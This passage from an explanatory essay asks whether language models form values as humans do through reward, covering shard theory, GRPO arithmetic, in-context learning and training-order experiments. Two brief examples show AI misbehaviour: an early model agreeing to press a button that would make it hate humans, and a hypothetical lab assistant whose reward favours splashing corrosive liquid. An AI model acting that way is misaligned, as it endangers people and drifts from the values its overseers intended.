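In another example from Douglas and colleagues, players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If everyone plays at random, one player in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because the model has also learned from the winners to follow a first diamond with two more, so it would always win if it started with a diamond. If it trains repeatedly on its own winning games,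 its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. This remedy requires both that the games be the model's own and that someone select the ones it won, which works much like a reward.

A pretrained model could have values even though it was trained without reward. Shard theory rules this out only by how it defines values, and the model might still have stable dispositions that guide what it does. Byrnes himself writes that "human-like desires, habits, and beliefs come along for the ride" when a model learns to behave like people. He thinks that kindness in internet text usually persists when circumstances change, and that models inherit this too. He worries that later reinforcement learning will outweigh what they inherited.

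Byrnes gives no experimental evidence that inherited desires work like the ones people develop through reward. Inherited desires also didn't develop by reinforcing themselves, as the baby's taste for juice did.

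## The case that the difference matters little

Quintin Pope, who proposed shard theory with Turner, thinks people and language models learn in much the same way. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that both learn mainly by predicting what comes next, and that most thinking comes from this, with "a little bit of RL on top" (reinforcement learning) to steer it. If he is right, the lack of reward in pretraining matters less than Byrnes believes, because reward makes up only a small part of human learning too. Pope cites Byrnes's writing in support of this picture of the brain. Both think the brain combines prediction with reinforcement learning, but they disagree about whether a language model combines them in a similar way.

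Pope later added a note to the transcript saying that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". He was responding to the interviewer, Daniel Filan, who had suggested that values will be very hard to predict or steer if they depend on which ideas a learner happens to form first. As evidence, Pope cited an experiment in which different image classifiers learned images in a similar order. But that experiment was about the order in which networks master examples, not what happens when someone changes the order in which the examples arrive.

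Turner leans the other way. In his diamond story, the AI begins to connect its behaviour into lasting goals, and to model itself, only once its own actions affect its training data. This doesn't strictly contradict Pope's note, which is about the order of the data rather than the AI's influence on it. But Pope also told Filan that the ways he could imagine to make training more like the brain probably wouldn't matter much.

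Some of Pope's evidence comes from brain recordings. Researchers can apply a linear formula to a language model's internal activity on a passage to predict brain activity in people processing the same passage. The predictions are much more accurate with a trained model than with an untrained one. This suggests that brains and models represent language in similar ways, but we can learn little from it about where preferences come from.

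Pope also argues that what a network learns depends mostly on its data rather than its design. Filan pointed out that people and language models learn from very different data, so by this argument they should turn out quite different. Pope replied that blind people get very different sensory data from sighted people, and that evolution probably didn't prepare the brain for this, yet he sees no important difference in their values. He concludes that people can learn morality from quite varied data. But blind children still move around, choose what to do and feel the consequences. Like a sighted child's experience, theirs comes in order, responds to their choices and includes rewards, so their case can't show what happens when those features are missing.

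He has a theoretical reason, too, for thinking that reward adds little that is new. In theory, he says, reinforcement learning is equivalent to sampling from the pretrained model on condition that the answer gets a high reward:

P(answer | high reward) = P(answer) × P(high reward | answer) / P(high reward)

Suppose a pretrained model gives a curt answer 90 percent of the time and a kind one 10 percent. Raters give a high reward to 10 percent of the curt answers and 90 percent of the kind ones. Then 18 percent of all answers get a high reward, and half of those are kind, so the trained model would be kind half the time. Reward would have selected among dispositions the model already had from pretraining.

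The formula also implies that two answers with the same chance of a high reward keep their original ratio. GRPO instead widens the lead of whichever correct answer is already more common. So in addition to selecting, at least one widely used method adds a self-reinforcing loop, which pretraining lacks.

Pope himself gives self-selection a larger role in several remarks. He thinks infants are probably biased towards looking at faces, which changes what they learn about and so influences their values. His research at the time was partly about keeping values stable in AI systems that choose their own training data, which would hardly be a problem if it didn't matter who chose the data. He also considers the lack of self-steering an advantage of language models. A person can think about moral philosophy for a while and adopt a new morality without any outward sign, whereas GPT-4's weights changed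 only when its developers trained it on text they could inspect.

### Plans that come to mind

In the same AXRP interview, Pope described two kinds of human value. One is a bias in which plans and outcomes come to mind, and the other is a preference among plans when a person compares them. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building first imagines firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that throws her body clear would also get her out, but the bias keeps that plan from coming to mind, so the person doesn't compare it with other options.

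Filan objected that people also tend to think of whatever is easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that the difference lies partly in what people endorse in themselves and each other. For example, you want to remain a good person, but you probably don't mind whether you remain better at Python than at JavaScript.

Pretraining could plausibly supply the first kind of value. People who chose their experiences have written about what they did, what else they considered and what they came to regret. To predict their writing well, a model has to learn which plans they find natural. Given the start of a story about a burning house, for example, the model would probably continue it by sending in firefighters, as those people would.

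But a pretrained model's bias depends on whom it is imitating. Pope himself says that GPT models can act on almost any values, depending on the prompt. If the story is about an arsonist, the model will come up with different plans. A person's bias also shifts with the situation, as shard theory emphasises, but a single history of rewards shaped all of it. A model can learn from text that recovering drinkers who keep bottles at home tend to relapse, and how they describe the craving, even though nothing has strengthened its own tendency to drink.

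A preference among plans may be harder to learn from text, because knowing which outcome is better doesn't guarantee acting on it. Pope describes research on pretrained models that had a concept of whether one sentence logically implies another. When researchers trained these models further to judge this, the models sometimes relied instead on how many words the two sentences shared. A model could similarly learn what people regard as a good outcome and still choose plans by some cruder feature.

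Pope's informal tests suggest that later models have some preferences about their own values. He asked several OpenAI models whether to press a button that would make them hate humans, and gave the bad argument that pressing it would be a good idea for anyone who hated humans. An early model, text-davinci-001, agreed when he framed the question positively. Text-davinci-003 refused but didn't find the flaw in the argument, while GPT-4 pointed out that it confused future preferences with present ones. Refusing to press the button resembles Udell's example of people who avoid heroin to protect their other values. But OpenAI was also training its GPT models on human feedback, so the answers don't show how much of these preferences came from pretraining.

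### Learning from other people's experiments

The examples with the prize and the slot machines showed how badly imitation can go when an expert knows something the records leave out. Imitators can do much better if the records show how the expert found things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments.

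The experiment used a simulated system with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed from run to run. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The learner trained only on records of these runs, learning to predict the expert's actions much as a language model learns to predict words.

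In the training records, D never affected E, either directly or through other variables. The researchers then let the learner act for itself on systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler ones, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

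The learner could also adapt its experiments to the situation. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner came to test each of those five once and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen the expert test.

A pretrained language model managed something similar. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture was the feature that mattered. In all four worked examples in its prompt, the answer was one of the same two features. Chinchilla could solve new cases where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

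Explanations also influenced what a learner pursued. In another experiment, the correct object in the training data stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the expert's choices didn't reveal which feature mattered. When the researchers later separated the three features, learners that had also been trained to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unusual shape. Those that had predicted explanations about texture chose by texture. This is the result most relevant to values, because written explanations, with no reward to the learner, determined which of three possible aims it pursued. However, the researchers set that aim by deciding what the explanations mentioned, and the learner didn't develop it through its own choices.

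Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They expect models that also train on their own actions to develop more reliable strategies. Their systems were small and contained no feedback loops. The learner also had to be able to act after training, because it couldn't discover the new connections just by observing.

Their method also depends on an expert having done the experimenting, since the expert's choices made the learner's data informative. The five-variable experiment mainly tests skill, since the researchers told the learner which variable to raise each time. It doesn't show that the learner would try to raise E without being told to.

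### Order inside the context

Shuffling leaves each document intact, so a model can still do in-context learning, which means adapting to the text in its current input without any change to its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) traced this ability partly to the way natural data come in clusters, a property they call burstiness. For example, a character's surname may be absent from thousands of pages and then appear thirty times in one story.

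To test this, they trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character for the network to label. In bursty sequences, three of the eight were examples of the same character as the ninth. Another character appeared three times too, so the network couldn't rely on picking the most common label. It could look back for the answer or, because each character kept the same label throughout training, recall it from earlier sequences. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so looking back rarely helped.

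Networks trained on more bursty sequences were better at labelling new characters from a few examples in context, but worse at recalling labels stored in their weights. Networks could do both when some characters were much more common than others, roughly as some words are in many languages. These results held for transformers, the type of network used in large language models, but the older recurrent networks the researchers tried didn't learn in context.

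Shuffling documents leaves these clusters intact, because all thirty mentions of the surname stay in the same story. But the experiment varied which items appeared together, not their order.

The order of examples within a context can also matter. In *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now old, a puzzle about coloured animals on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. The models saw nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and had to place the other sixteen. Like people, they did better on this task when the row and the column came one after the other than when the nine examples were mixed.

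When Russin and colleagues trained small networks on the puzzle from scratch, changing their weights, mixed examples worked better than blocks, which led to catastrophic forgetting. So shuffled training can produce a model that benefits from orderly examples in its context. Russin and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that this benefit comes from the training text, because people tend to write so that readers can build on one example after another.

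However, networks and people respond differently to order. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and many small transformers on another puzzle. Images and digits formed a ring, and the right digit for an image was always three steps clockwise from it. Learners could work out this rule or memorise each image's digit.

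When all images were equally common in training, people averaged 85.7 percent on new images, where only the rule helped, but were at chance when they had to rely on memory. When a few images dominated, they scored 97.4 percent from memory and only 17 percent on new images. Transformers showed the same trade-off. People also benefited from seeing more varied examples early in training, but the transformers did not. This supports Pope's claim that networks aren't very sensitive to order, but counts against his claim that brains learn in the same way. The transformers had only two layers, so large language models may respond differently.

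What a model learns in context also disappears when the context ends. The forum post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* proposed that "earlier in the conversation" is ChatGPT's equivalent of "earlier in life". A commenter replied that the context is closer to short-term memory, and the writer, who later withdrew most of the post, asked whether anything turns it into long-term memory. In-context learning alone doesn't, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Developers would have to train the model on the conversation later or save notes for it to read in its next context.

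Successful in-context learning can reduce what a network stores in its weights during training. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) explain in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* that a network makes fewer errors when it can work out the answer from the context, so gradient descent changes its weights less and the network retains less. Frank sees a similar trade-off in people, according to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025). Errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while getting things right from context makes people more flexible but doesn't engage that memory in the same way.

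In a conversation, unlike in pretraining, each of the model's answers affects what the user writes next, and praise from the user may change later answers. But unless someone stores the conversation, the next one starts from the same weights, with nothing from the first in its context. The baby who enjoyed her juice this morning, by contrast, is more likely to reach for it tomorrow.

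## The case that on-policy reinforcement learning restores it

Richard Sutton and David Silver, the architect of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, expect AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that when researchers turned from game-playing programs to language models, AI lost the ability to "self-discover its own knowledge". They think reinforcement learning can restore that ability.

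One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. Through reinforcement learning, it then generated another 100 million, about a thousand times as many, by constantly interacting with the checking system.

Silver and Sutton write about what AI systems can do rather than what they value, but the process they describe has the loop between action and reward that shard theory requires. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning to driving a car and imitation to riding in the passenger seat. Both people see the road, but what the driver learns depends on how they drive, so they discover their own weaknesses.

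### One update with eight answers

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO, the method Lochab and colleagues compared to an urn, the "workhorse" for improving how language models reason. An update begins with a prompt, such as a math problem whose answer the developers know. The model writes several answers, say eight, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program then gives each answer a reward of 1 if its result is correct and 0 otherwise.

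Suppose two of the eight are correct. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of the group, using a formula that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

For this group, the numbers are:

mean reward = 2/8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433

advantage of a correct answer = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

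advantage of a wrong answer = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The advantages add up to zero, because two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58. Rarer successes count for more, so if only one answer in eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65.

Finally, the weights change. In simplified form, the rule is:

change in weights = learning rate × average of (advantage × gradient of the token's log-probability)

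The gradient here is the direction that makes a token more likely. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Pretraining uses the same rule with an advantage of 1 for every token, since its loss is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. But GRPO trains the model on tokens it produced itself instead of tokens someone else wrote, and the advantage depends on the reward its answer received.

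Credit assignment in GRPO is about as crude as the 30-second rule that Udell imagined for newborns. Every token in a correct answer gets the same advantage, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose both correct answers begin with "Well" and the other six with "First". The update makes "Well" more likely, although the word had nothing to do with the success, just as the baby's leg kick had nothing to do with the juice. If all eight answers began with "First" and were equally long, the effects on that word would cancel out exactly. Over many groups, useless habits should appear about equally often in right and wrong answers, so their effects should roughly cancel too.

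### What the model never tries

If all eight answers are wrong, each gets the mean reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however close some of the answers came. The model also learns nothing if all eight are correct. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) mentions one exception, a term that some developers add to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, but this term doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

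So the model has to try an approach before reward can strengthen it directly. The baby likewise had to get juice into her mouth by chance before she could learn to like it. In Byrnes's illustration, a model fresh from pretraining solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will include a correct answer. At his figure for an untrained network, 10⁻⁵⁰, this would never happen in practice. Practice on other problems can make the model more likely to try a new approach.

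In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge concludes that reinforcement learning on language models "simply does not (yet) have to explore", because pretraining has already given the model a huge range of possible behaviour. If a useful behaviour is too rare, developers usually add examples of it in mid-training, a late part of pretraining with selected data, rather than wait for the model to discover it. Earlier game-playing programs started from nothing and could get stuck, because a bad policy produced bad data, which made the policy worse.

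Olmo 3 goes through even more offline training before reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues first trained its reasoning version on written examples of reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They found that reinforcement learning helped more after both stages than after the first alone.

A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits it learned from millions of people, and reward mostly strengthens some of them over others. This weakens the comparison with the baby, whose first actions are nearly random.

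### Who picks the problems

Developers choose the prompts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them back for testing. Each batch in their standard setup had 768 answers, 16 to each of 48 problems. At that rate, one pass through the remaining problems takes about 1,100 updates, and they made several passes. When a problem came up again, the model's weights had changed and it wrote new answers, whereas a web page repeated in pretraining has the same text each time.

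Developers also want problems of the right difficulty. If a share *p* of the eight answers is correct, the advantages of the correct ones add up to:

8 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

This is 3.46 for two correct answers, peaks at 4 when half are correct, and is zero when none or all are correct. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers therefore test the model before large-scale training and keep only the problems it solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

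Some developers repeat this selection as training goes on. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses a problem only if the current model's success rate on it falls between two limits. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, throws out groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. *NGRPO* (2025) criticises this because the model then learns nothing from its failures on the hardest problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports using such a filter with GRPO, though training on hard problems could still become unstable when a rare correct answer appeared.

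With filters like these, the model's performance affects which problems it learns from, but in the opposite direction to the effect in shard theory. The baby got more juice as it got better at finding it, whereas a model that gets very good at geometry answers all its geometry problems correctly, and those problems drop out of its training. Similarly, a teacher who moves a pupil on to harder exercises bases the decision on the pupil's results, not on what she would like to do next.

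Self-reinforcement can still happen within a problem, because GRPO can make the more common correct solution even more common relative to other correct ones. So this kind of training can give a model a preference for, say, algebraic solutions over diagrams, but the model won't get more problems that suit algebra as a result.

### Slightly outdated answers

Training that developers describe as on-policy often uses answers from a slightly older version of the model. Writing answers takes much longer than scoring them, and a few answers run far longer than the rest, so computers would sit idle if every update waited for the slowest. Developers therefore let some machines write answers while others update the weights. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, the writing machines receive new weights in the middle of an answer, so one version of the model may write the beginning and a later one the end.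 They found that training worked best when answer writing could lag at most eight updates behind.

The update corrects for the lag by comparing probabilities. If the older version gave a token a 20 percent chance and the current one gives it 30 percent, the token counts 1.5 times as much. Developers cap this ratio so that no single token dominates.

The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and even this tiny mismatch matters. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last step, the plateau of their fitted success-rate curve rose from 52 to 61 percent.

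Millidge points out that older game-playing programs could learn from stored games played by long-outdated versions of themselves. He suspects that pretrained models tolerate such data much less well because they are so finely adjusted that almost any push in a slightly wrong direction does damage, though he calls this explanation speculative.

A lag of eight updates makes little difference to the question of values. Unlike a web page that somebody wrote in 2015, the answers still come from a nearly identical model and reflect its habits.

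### How much reinforcement learning there is

Reinforcement learning used to take up a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. They also report that the computing power used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake that consists mostly of prediction. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, suggests that with AI agents, reinforcement learning may now take a larger share of computing power than that comparison implies.

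Byrnes mentions a guess that reinforcement learning uses 20 percent of total training compute for leading models, and he thinks the share could be over half. These figures are uncertain because leading companies rarely publish them. But he argues that even if reinforcement learning used half the compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information a model receives in training. A correct-or-incorrect grade carries at most one bit for an answer of perhaps thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gives the model feedback on every token.

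Millidge accepts the bit count but thinks it matters which bits a model gets. Most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task, while the reward measures only success at that task. He reports that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates. He also says that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well, which suggests that the reward contributes to the gains, beyond the effect of learning from its own behaviour.

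A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a similar point about values. Knowing which pastry a bakery in Norway is famous for requires information but doesn't affect a model's goals, which might take very little information to change. Byrnes replied that pretraining also supplies something like goals. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, expectations like this can turn into actions. So both stages may contribute to what a model pursues, and we can't determine how much each contributes from the compute or the number of bits.

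### The six properties again

Some kinds of reinforcement learning restore more of the toddler's situation than others. The table covers training on single answers to problems with checkable results, on long tasks where an agent uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and on conversations with real users.

| Property | Single answers | Long tasks with tools | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|
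| Order in time | Within an answer, but not between problems | Over many steps, but not between tasks | Within a conversation; between conversations only if the system keeps a record |
| Influence on what is observed next | Only through its own earlier tokens | Yes; its actions change what the tools return | Yes; its answers affect what the user writes |
| Choice of task | No | Only of steps towards a goal that developers set | No; users choose, though its answers affect who comes back |
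| Reward for one's own acts | Yes | Yes, often only at the end | Yes, if developers train on users' reactions |
| Continuity without resets | Only the weights carry over | Until the task ends | Users remember, but the model usually starts afresh |
| Who sets the reward | Developers, through a checking program | Developers, through tests or graders | Users, through reactions that developers decide to count |

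On-policy reinforcement learning restores reward for the model's own acts in all three cases. It also restores influence, though only weakly for single answers. For example, if the model writes "wheel" where "chain" was right, it has to continue from "wheel", and the final reward reflects whether it recovered.

An agent with tools has more influence over what it sees. To fix a bug, it might open a file, change a line, run the tests and read an error message that it would not have seen if it had changed a different line. If the tests later pass, the reward strengthens the whole sequence, including the decision to open that file. This is close to how Turner imagines separate habits joining into a plan.

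The resets are harder to remove, because GRPO relies on them. It compares each answer with the average for its group, and that comparison works only if every attempt starts from the same situation, so developers restore the original program before each one. Several copies of the model can then work on the same bug at once without seeing each other's attempts, and training updates a single set of weights using all of them. A toddler can't try the same staircase 16 times from exactly the same starting point, because each attempt changes her or her situation. She may get a bruise, for example, or her parent may become more cautious.

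Training on live users could bring back a feedback loop that the other two lack. Suppose a company regularly updates a general assistant using its users' ratings, and the assistant happens to be good at recipes. People who cook get good results and come back, so more of the next update's conversations are about cooking, and the assistant gets even better at it. The same loop strengthened the juice habit, except that here the users do the choosing.

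The reward in such a system might also favour a different value. In Turner's diamond story, the AI develops only a weak interest in human approval because approval rarely leads to its rewards. An assistant that learns from ratings, however, would get nearly all of its rewards through approval.

Silver and Sutton would rather judge an action by its consequences than by an expert's opinion of it. In their example, an expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will turn out, but a user who has eaten it can report whether it was good. They also propose letting users influence the reward. Someone who wants to get fitter might have an assistant whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would gradually adjust how much each counts. They admit that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people would have fewer chances to step in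 when a system acts on its own for long periods.

In *The Missing Reward* (2025), Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, argues that this still leaves the important decisions to people, whose work merely shifts from selecting data to designing rewards. In one of his examples, an AI laboratory assistant is told to finish a test efficiently. When the sample turns acidic, its reward favours adding a strong base quickly, even if that splashes corrosive liquid around. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but they would have to foresee every other accident too. Wen would instead build the system on active inference, with a preference against spills among its built-in expectations, though presumably somebody would have to specify that preference as well.

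Wen's objection is weaker against shard theory than against the idea of a fully independent AI, because the baby didn't design her reward circuits either. But her circuits respond to whatever she finds wherever she goes, while a model's checking program works only on the problems its developers have chosen.

The most defensible position therefore lies between Byrnes's view and the hopes of Silver and Sutton. Reinforcement learning does restore the loop between act and reward, but it hasn't yet given models a choice of tasks or a continuous life. Silver and Sutton write that the language models of 2025 usually carry little or no information from one episode to the next, and that they aim only at results within the current one. If shard theory is right, this kind of training should more readily produce dispositions about how to succeed at a task than about which tasks to seek out.

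Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn continuously from experience, according to NVIDIA, one of its partners. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it plans to do without pretraining altogether. A system like that would inherit no habits from human writing, so any values it developed would have to come from its own experience and the rewards its designers chose.

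## Does the order of training data leave a lasting mark?

Researchers can test Pope's claim that deep learning isn't very order dependent by training networks on the same data in different orders. Any difference between the finished networks that is due only to the order is an order effect. Of the six properties, these experiments concern only order in time, because the network never chooses its data or receives a reward. An order effect could make a model learn faster or end up with better skills, but it would bear directly on values only if it changed the model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways.

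### Two updates in either order

Suppose a network has a single weight, *x*, and two training examples that pull it in different directions. Example A has the loss ½(*x* − 1)², which is lowest at *x* = 1. Example B has the loss ½*x*², which is lowest at 0. Their gradients are *x* − 1 and *x*. If the weight starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, one update on each example gives:

A, then B: 0.5 → 0.55 → 0.495

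B, then A: 0.5 → 0.45 → 0.505

The two results are 0.01 apart because the first update moves the weight, which changes the gradient of the second example. B moves the weight slightly more from 0.55 than it would have from 0.5. In each case the weight ends up slightly closer to the value that best fits the last example.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general formula for two small steps:

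(weights after A, then B) − (weights after B, then A) ≈ *η*² × (*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *g* is an example's gradient at the starting point, and *H* is its curvature, or how the gradient changes as the weights change. In the example, both curvatures are 1 and the gradients are −0.5 and 0.5, so the formula gives 0.1² × (−0.5 − 0.5) = −0.01, as expected.

The learning rate is squared here, so cutting it tenfold makes each update ten times smaller but the effect of swapping two updates a hundred times smaller. If A and B had their lowest loss at the same value of *x*, the two terms would cancel and the order would make no difference.

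The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most optimisers also use recent gradients. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), this makes order effects proportional to the learning rate instead of its square. If each update also repeats 90 percent of the previous one, A followed by B gives 0.54, and B followed by A gives 0.46. The gap is eight times as large as before, and it now favours the first example because its push has been applied almost twice. Over a long run this mostly evens out, since every example's push continues into later updates, though the pushes from the last few examples are cut short when training ends.

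### When order effects cancel and when they add up

The same reasoning extends to a whole pass through the data. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) sets out an approximation from earlier work by Smith and colleagues, which in words is:

change in weights ≈ −*η* × (sum of all gradients) + *η*² × (sum over all pairs of the later example's curvature × the earlier example's gradient)

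The first part is the same for every order. The second part depends on which example of each pair came first. In a random shuffle, each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so the effects of swapping them cancel when we average over many shuffles. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) shows that, for plain gradient descent, what remains works like a small extra penalty added to the loss. The argument doesn't apply to Adam, an optimiser that many developers use for language models.

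However, developers train a large model with one shuffle, not with the average of many. The one-weight network shows how much this can matter. With 20 updates on A and 20 on B, the final weight depends on the order as follows:

| Order of the 40 updates | Final weight |
|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 0.11 |
| All of B, then all of A | 0.89 |
| A, B, A, B and so on | 0.47 |
| B, A, B, A and so on | 0.53 |
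| Random | 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 |

When the two examples alternate, every pair has the same order, and the gap of 0.01 grows to about 0.05. It stops growing there because later updates partly erase the effect of earlier ones. Training in blocks produces a far larger gap, since nothing pulls the weight back towards A during the 20 updates on B. This is a simple case of catastrophic forgetting. With a random order, the weight usually ends somewhat off centre, mainly because of which examples happened to come last. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduces this effect.

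The example exaggerates the problem because its single weight can't satisfy both A and B. A large network can often satisfy both by giving different answers in different contexts.

LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that a consistent order of training data can itself teach a network something. With sparse training data, a network reached 99.5 percent accuracy on test data after 487 passes in one fixed order and 659 passes in another. LeDoux estimates that the order accounted for about 85 percent of the total gradient in each pass. But pretraining is usually a single pass, so no order repeats. *Optimizer Memory* also points out that order can make up a large share of the gradient at each step without much affecting where training ends.

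Sweeney tested the two-step formula by using it to predict which order of two datasets would give a lower loss on a third. For training on instructions, the prediction was right 98.1 percent of the time after one update per dataset, but only 73.1 percent after 20. In another test, on a small Llama model, it was right 65.3 percent of the time after 50 updates per dataset, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In most of these experiments, Sweeney trained only parts of a network's last layer, about 1 to 2 percent of its weights. The formula therefore works well for neighbouring updates, but we can't use it to predict which effects of order survive a pretraining run of more than a million updates.

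### Sorting the same text from easy to hard

The alternative is to train whole models on the same text in different orders. Most such experiments use a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training material, often from easy to hard.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) sorted 10 billion tokens of English web text by each of six measures of difficulty. They trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on each sorted version and another on the same text in random order, then compared average scores on eight tests of common sense, reading and knowledge. With five of the six measures, the model trained on sorted text scored higher for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The gap then narrowed, and by the end most of the models were level with the random-order model or slightly ahead. Sorting by variety of vocabulary worked best. That model's peak score was 1.8 percent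 higher than the random-order model's, and it reached that peak with 17.9 percent fewer updates.

A model that peaks partway through sorted text has seen only the easier documents, so it may have benefited from missing the hard or garbled ones. To check this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the documents that three of the models had read before their peaks and trained new models on them. The new models beat the ordinary random baseline, so part of the gain came from the selection of documents. But they still did worse than the models that had read the same documents in order. This comparison slightly favours sorting, because the researchers chose the point at which each sorted model performed best.

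In the paper's cleanest comparison, the early order of the data still made a difference after an equal amount of shuffled text. The vocabulary-sorted model finished all 10 billion tokens, and then it and the random model each trained on another 10 billion in random order. Both had then trained on the same 20 billion tokens, but the model that began with sorted text scored 2.6 percent higher. A model with 3 billion weights gained 2.0 percent when it trained on 20 billion sorted tokens followed by 20 billion shuffled ones.

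These gains are small, and some of the tests were too hard to show much. A model with 0.5 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens, scored 19.3 percent on science questions that mostly have four options and 48.9 percent on a test with two options, both no better than guessing. The researchers got similar results when they repeated six other settings, but they don't report repeating this one. Their longest runs used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

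Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models for longer, on 300 billion tokens. They cut a large text collection into sequences of 2,048 tokens and presented the same sequences in four orders: randomly, by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, and by how varied the verbs are. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on all four orders. For a model with 1 billion weights, they could run only the random and verb orders.

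The largest differences appeared in a few points of grammar. The models had to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Final accuracy, in percent, was:

| Grammar test | Order | 14 million weights | 70 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing object | Random | 42.4 | 63.9 | 83.7 |
| Questions about a missing object | By verb variety | 54.6 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
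| Superlative quantifiers such as "at least" | Random | 61.9 | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Superlative quantifiers such as "at least" | By word frequency | 35.5 | 43.8 | 89.1 |

A good order for one skill could be a bad one for another, and in both of these tests the differences had largely disappeared or reversed at 410 million weights. On a test of where words like "ever" can appear, though, the largest frequency-ordered model was still 15 points behind the randomly ordered one. Scores on that test varied widely from one model size to the next, so a single run is weak evidence.

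Elgaar and Amiri also tracked 14 measurements of the weights during training. Their smallest models went through the same sequence of phases under all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. Small models trained in random order became less stable late in training, and their loss eventually got worse. In models with 410 million weights, the difference in stability between orders had mostly disappeared.

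In one check, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order for a model with 31 million weights, and the model lost its late advantage in accuracy. This is an order effect, since every model read the same sequences. But sorting also rearranged the topics. The frequency order, for example, put more computer code early and more general web pages late. Difficulty may therefore not be the cause, and the result doesn't show that easy text should come first.

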